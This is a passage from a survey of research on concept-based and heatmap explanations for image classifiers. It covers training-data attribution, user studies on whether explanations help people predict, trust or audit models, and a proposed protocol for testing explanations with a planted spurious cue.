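A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each of 2,000 examples adds 0.005 to a total s, and the strength of a concept is 1 − e^(−s), so that it levels off as evidence accumulates:

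| Examples removed | Total s | Strength of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.99993 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 1,800 | 1 | 0.63 |
| All 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Removing any one of the 2,000 examples lowers the behaviour's strength by about 0.0000002, so an accurate influence score would be close to zero for each of them, even though together they are entirely responsible for the behaviour. The individual scores would add up to about 0.0005 instead of 1, because each one measures the effect of removing a single example while the other 1,999 are still there.

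Facts can behave similarly. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that linked the two names in a fact, along with many that mentioned only one of them. Their Wikipedia model lost only 261 of the roughly 660 tested facts it had learned. Their search may have missed some wordings, and a model can sometimes choose the right answer from what it knows about similar facts. By contrast, a small set of examples was responsible for the model learning the rare patterns that Yang and colleagues planted in one to three images, because it could not learn those patterns from the rest of the data.

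If a behaviour has many weak sources, it makes more sense to trace it to a group of examples that share a concept than to individual examples. Kowal and colleagues tried this by removing all the examples in which the most influential latents were active. The removal changed the evil score more when they chose the latents by Concept Influence than by ordinary influence. For the turtle classifier, an auditor could retrain the network four times, leaving out a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the 975 beach pictures. Each retrained network needs a comparison network trained without the same number of random leatherback pictures, because a smaller class is harder to learn. If reliance on the beach falls only when most of the beach pictures are gone, a list of the ten most influential ones would be misleading, even if the ranking were accurate.

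## Testing whether people draw the right conclusions

An auditor may show that a turtle classifier relies on beaches and trace this to 975 photographs. The finding helps only if people draw the right conclusions from it. They may misread a correct explanation or believe a false one, so researchers also test explanations on people.

These studies measure four outcomes, and often treat success in one as evidence of another:

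| Outcome | How to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ask people to rate it or choose between several | A biologist finds the list of concepts clear |
| Trusting the model | Compare how often people accept its answers with how often it is right | She accepts 90% of the answers from a model that is right 70% of the time |
| Predicting the model | Hide the explanation and ask what the model will answer for new inputs | She expects it to miss a turtle at sea |
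| Deciding better | Compare people's accuracy with and without the explanation, and with the model's own | She sorts more pictures correctly than before |

Some user studies measure none of these four outcomes. Elisha and colleagues gave 58 people a matching task much like the one Grobrügge and colleagues used. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports an odd-one-out test like ACE's with 72 people. In the *ConceptViz* (2025) study, 12 computer science students tried a tool for exploring a language model's latents. Recognising a concept is only a first step towards any of the four outcomes.

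### Predicting the model's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested how well 1,150 online workers could predict a model's answers. In each of three rounds, participants saw five example pictures with the model's answers, then guessed its answers for seven new ones. Most groups also saw heatmaps for the example pictures, but never for the new ones. One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps that marked whatever stands out to the eye, regardless of the model. About 30 people in each group passed the effort checks.

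The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds. For the animals, the model was wrong about half of the pictures, so people who simply named the animal would do no better than chance.

| Task | No explanation | Best of six heatmap methods | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a model that relied on the background | 61.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% | 1.13 |
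| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 60.0% | 1.00 |

The heatmaps clearly helped people notice that the first model relied on snow and grass. The unrelated heatmaps didn't help (58.6%), so the gain didn't come just from having more to look at. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps marked parts of the two species that look much alike, so people learned which parts of the image the model used but not which features it detected there.

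They also checked whether an automatic test could have predicted these results. The usual test deletes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. Some of the methods that did best on this test were among the least useful to people.

The evidence is mixed on whether concepts can supply the missing "what". In an earlier study by Leon Sixt and colleagues, people had to work out which features of artificial pictures influenced a classifier. Neither of the two explanations tested, one of which used concepts, improved on the baseline. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, concepts also did little to help online workers guess a scene classifier's answers.

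People seem to do better when they can act on a list of concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) describe two such studies in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In one, people chose which concepts to remove from a model after the correlations in its data had changed. Their choices worked better than random ones and nearly as well as those made by an automatic search. In the other, users of a document recommender edited the concepts in their profiles, which improved the recommender's accuracy by 20–47%.

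### Believing wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, on two kinds of heatmap and two kinds of model that compare parts of a picture with prototypes. Most studies used bird pictures without species names, so that people had to rely on the explanation.

In one task, people saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. With Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, they accepted 72.4% of the right answers but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. If the model were right for 70 of 100 pictures, people would accept about 51 right answers and 20 wrong ones. An answer they accepted would then have about a 72% chance of being right, barely above the 70% chance they would have started with before reading the explanation. With the other three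 methods, people accepted 54–63% of the wrong answers.

In a second task, people saw four possible answers, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the model was wrong, they could still identify its answer 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps therefore gave people some idea of what the model had answered but hardly any idea of whether that answer was correct.

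People liked the explanations much more than these results justify. They rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good" and lowered the rating slightly after seeing their scores. To switch to a model without explanations, they required it to be more accurate by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving.

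*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE has people rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which they do unreliably, and that it doesn't show them the numbers that prototype models use to reach an answer. Both are reasonable criticisms of the prototype studies, but neither applies to the task of choosing between four heatmaps.

### Flaws that nobody has mentioned

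An auditor often has to find a flaw without knowing what it is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted flaws to see whether people could do this. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the added signal, they took pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and calculated

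spurious score = pictures that switch to the linked class / pictures tested

A network counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The table shows median ratings:

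| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning. That conclusion may be slightly too harsh, because heatmaps and TCAV scores both lowered the flawed model's median rating to 3, a point below the normal model's. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided reviewer might well let the model through.

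TCAV helps only if someone thinks of testing the right concept. Among networks that estimated age from hand x-rays, TCAV scores for the regions a radiologist would examine did not differ significantly between flawed and normal networks. TCAV also struggled to detect the blur when researchers tested for it. An automatic search for concepts would not necessarily have solved the problem, because the segmentation that ACE starts with isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and did not work for stripes or blur.

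*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can reveal an unknown signal. It compares explanations from flawed and normal models. People can notice a flaw only if the explanations differ measurably, but an auditor who has no normal model for comparison may still miss the difference.

### Clinicians and card players

Furby and colleagues tested whether concepts improve people's decisions, using concept bottleneck models as a second opinion. In the first of their two studies, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs from SkinCon as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. All the clinicians saw the model's concepts and could correct them with sliders, and six also saw saliency maps.

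Clinicians with saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those without them (p = 0.09). Accuracy was nearly the same for clinicians who changed concepts and those who did not (78.6% and 78.0%, p = 0.46). Every clinician saw concepts, so the study can't show whether concepts helped.

Clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis for 81.8% of the pictures where they left the concepts alone, and for 65.6% of those where they changed some (p = 0.03). Furby and colleagues take the second figure, which is close to the model's accuracy of 70%, as a sign that changing concepts helped clinicians to trust the model the right amount. However, that figure comes from only 32 diagnoses, and clinicians probably changed concepts mainly when they already doubted the model. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy is also weak evidence of good judgement, because a clinician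 who accepted four of the model's seven right answers out of ten, and all three wrong ones, would also agree with it 70% of the time.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack each, the first without help. The model predicted concepts from a picture of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand, and suggested a move. A move counted as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide, so luck didn't affect the score. One version of the model chose the right move for 98.9% of test hands and the other for 81.3%. There were eight groups of about 13 people, one for each combination of model version and four kinds of explanation.

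| What people saw besides the suggested move | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts they could correct, but did not | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts they could correct, and did | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| The same with saliency maps, no corrections | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| The same with saliency maps, corrections | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Without any help, people chose the right move 74.4% of the time. Those who saw concepts did about five points better than those who saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042). This is the study's best evidence that concepts improve decisions, but it isn't strong. The two groups had only about 26 people each, and the test was one-tailed, so it could detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test, which could also detect harm, would give p ≈ 0.084.

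Furby and colleagues also report ten p-values, most from one-tailed tests, and mention no correction for multiple tests. The strictest common correction would require each to be below 0.005, and none is. Five are below 0.05, all of them above 0.03. Chance would usually produce fewer than five such results in ten independent tests, but several of these tests use the same people, so they are not independent. The benefit is plausible, but a larger study is needed to confirm it.

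The results for corrections are weaker. Only 23 of the 52 people who could correct concepts did so. They agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had changed a concept, while agreement on all other moves was 77.1% (p = 0.041). Part of this gap arises because changing a concept can change the suggested move, and the researchers counted agreement with either the original suggestion or a later one. If only the final suggestion counts, agreement was 83.3%, compared with 76.7% for the original suggestion on the same moves, a difference of 4 moves out of 60.

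Players who made corrections were not significantly more accurate, with p = 0.27 or 0.195 depending on the comparison group. Furby and colleagues describe a slight trend towards higher accuracy among these players, but their table gives 83.3% for players who made corrections and 84.7% for the rest. Since the players who made corrections agreed with the model more without being more accurate, they may have trusted it too much. Players also chose whether to make corrections, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

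The corrections didn't work as well as the simulated ones in Koh and colleagues' experiments. They often made the concepts more accurate, but they improved the answers of only the inaccurate Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weight concepts differently than people would.

### A background that never changes

Some concept explanations consist of example images that activate the network in a similar way, and people have to work out what the images share. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people object when the images share something irrelevant. They showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with five concept images beside it and a simulated classifier's decision about whether the situation was dangerous. People then rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

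The concept images could match the photograph in up to four features. When a feature matched inconsistently, only two or three of the five images shared it with the photograph.

| Feature | Same in all concept images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The first three features are relevant to danger, so it makes sense to prefer a model that represents them consistently. The background isn't relevant, and a model that relies on it may fail at another location. People should therefore have given lower ratings when the background stayed the same, but the ratings barely differed (p = 0.100). Only 5 of the 59 people (8.5%) rated varied backgrounds at least five points higher. Another 14 preferred the same background, and 40 showed no clear preference.

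Participants had already seen a video warning that concept images can be too similar, and that the AI might then fail to recognise other images. Yet when the distance varied, they gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same (p = 0.010), even though the model then seemed to have learned the location instead of the danger.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people answered an easier question than what the model used. They may have asked which features matter to danger, and ignored the background because it doesn't. The experiment doesn't show whether people overlooked the repeated background or saw it and didn't mind. All the photographs came from one railway testing site, so a repeated background may also have looked normal. Asking people directly which features the model used would help settle this.

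The participants were novices, so railway or AI experts might do better. But the study used no real classifier, and a real bias could be harder to spot because the same background would rarely repeat exactly. Müller and Klausing point out that earlier successes in finding biases mostly involved features that are easy to isolate, such as a watermark. For the turtle classifier, it would be safer to write "all five examples show a beach" than to show five turtles on beaches and rely on the reader to notice.

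### How correct an explanation has to be

Explanations are never perfectly accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much their errors affect people's ability to predict an AI's answers. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. They marked this stretch with a heatmap, which they positioned to overlap it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

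| Overlap | Correct predictions | People who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of the benefit was gone at 70% overlap. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with anything from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain.

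Of the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could say what the AI was looking for. Nine described a wrong rule, and two said they had found no pattern or described only the heatmap. A good prediction score therefore doesn't guarantee that someone can explain the model, although an abstract pattern is also hard to put into words.

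People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor substitute for the test. At 55% overlap, where predictions were close to chance, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap. The ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43).

Every participant saw an explanation, so the study did not test whether a poor one is worse than none. It also used heatmaps, and its overlap levels don't translate directly to concepts, because a description fidelity of 0.70 is a different quantity from an overlap of 70%. Baer and colleagues suggest running the same kind of experiment on concept-based explanations. Researchers could give people descriptions of latents with different levels of fidelity and see at what level people's predictions start to fail.

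### Whether first impressions matter

People who see a model's best answers first may trust it too much afterwards. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies that partly disagree about this. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who saw correct answers early relied on the model too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw errors early underestimated it. In 2020, Donald Honeycutt and colleagues had compared whole sessions and found no effect of order on trust.

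Pesenti and colleagues ran two larger experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked the face a model had found, and either confirmed the box or moved it. In the first experiment, the model was right 60% of the time overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed level for the third. People's own boxes covered 75–76% of the face on average in all three groups. The groups differed most clearly on difficult pictures where the model was wrong. People's boxes overlapped the model's by 19% in the group that saw many errors early, and by 24% in the other two.

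In the second experiment, the model's accuracy differed between groups in the first session. After a supposed update, all groups saw the same second session, in which every group agreed with the model 61–63% of the time.

Order therefore seems to matter little in tasks like this one, where people can usually see whether a box is on a face. It might matter more when people can't easily check an explanation, as with a list of concepts and weights. Nourani's participants also chose which items to inspect and could not correct the model, which may explain the different result. Showing each person the items in a new random order takes no extra work and prevents most of the problem.

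### A test protocol

The experiments above suggest how a developer could test whether concept explanations would help biologists notice that a turtle classifier relies on something it shouldn't.

1. *Plant a flaw and verify it.* Add a date stamp to nearly all the leatherback pictures and to no others, then train a network on them. Next, add the stamp to 200 pictures that the network assigns to other classes. If 184 of them switch to "leatherback", the spurious score is 0.92, which is above Adebayo and colleagues' threshold of 0.85. Train a second network on unstamped pictures to measure false alarms.
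2. *Use the real explanation method.* Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues left 19 studies out of their healthcare review because people had simulated the AI. Real models and explanation methods have limitations that a simulation can hide.
3. *Recruit the intended users.* Here they are biologists who sort underwater pictures. Online workers can help to find confusing instructions, but their results may not carry over.
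4. *Include a control group without explanations.* Assign people at random, and show both groups the same pictures and the same answers from the network. Don't mention the stamp to either group. A third group could see explanations that belong to other pictures, to check that extra material doesn't help by itself.
5. *Test predictions.* After a practice phase, hide the explanations and ask what the network will answer for 20 new pictures. Use five leatherbacks with a stamp, five without, five loggerheads with a stamp and five without, and choose pictures for which the network follows the stamp. Someone who goes by the animal will get 10 right, and someone who has noticed the stamp can get all 20.
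6. *Measure the other outcomes separately.* Ask people to describe what the network relies on, rate the explanation, and say whether they would use the network. Then give them new pictures to sort with its help, and compare their accuracy with the control group's and with the network's own.
7. *Work out the sample size in advance.* Choose prediction accuracy as the main outcome and decide on the smallest difference worth detecting.

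For a two-tailed test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

where SD is the standard deviation of people's scores. Baer and colleagues planned their study with an SD of 0.173, but the group with fully correct explanations turned out to have an SD of 0.237. With the larger value and a difference of 10 percentage points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.0562 / 0.01 ≈ 88.1, so each group needs 89 people. With six people per group, as in the dermatology study, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 38 points.

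If 178 biologists are hard to find, giving each person more pictures to predict will help by reducing the part of the SD that comes from lucky guesses, but it won't remove the differences between people who notice the stamp and people who don't.

The developer should also look at the individual scores, because an average can hide a split like the one Baer and colleagues found. Suppose the biologists with explanations average 60% and the control group averages 50%. Everyone with an explanation may have improved a little, or one in five may have noticed the stamp and predicted every answer correctly while the rest guessed. In the second case, a single reviewer would have a 20% chance of finding the flaw, and the chance that at least one of five independent reviewers finds it would be 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.
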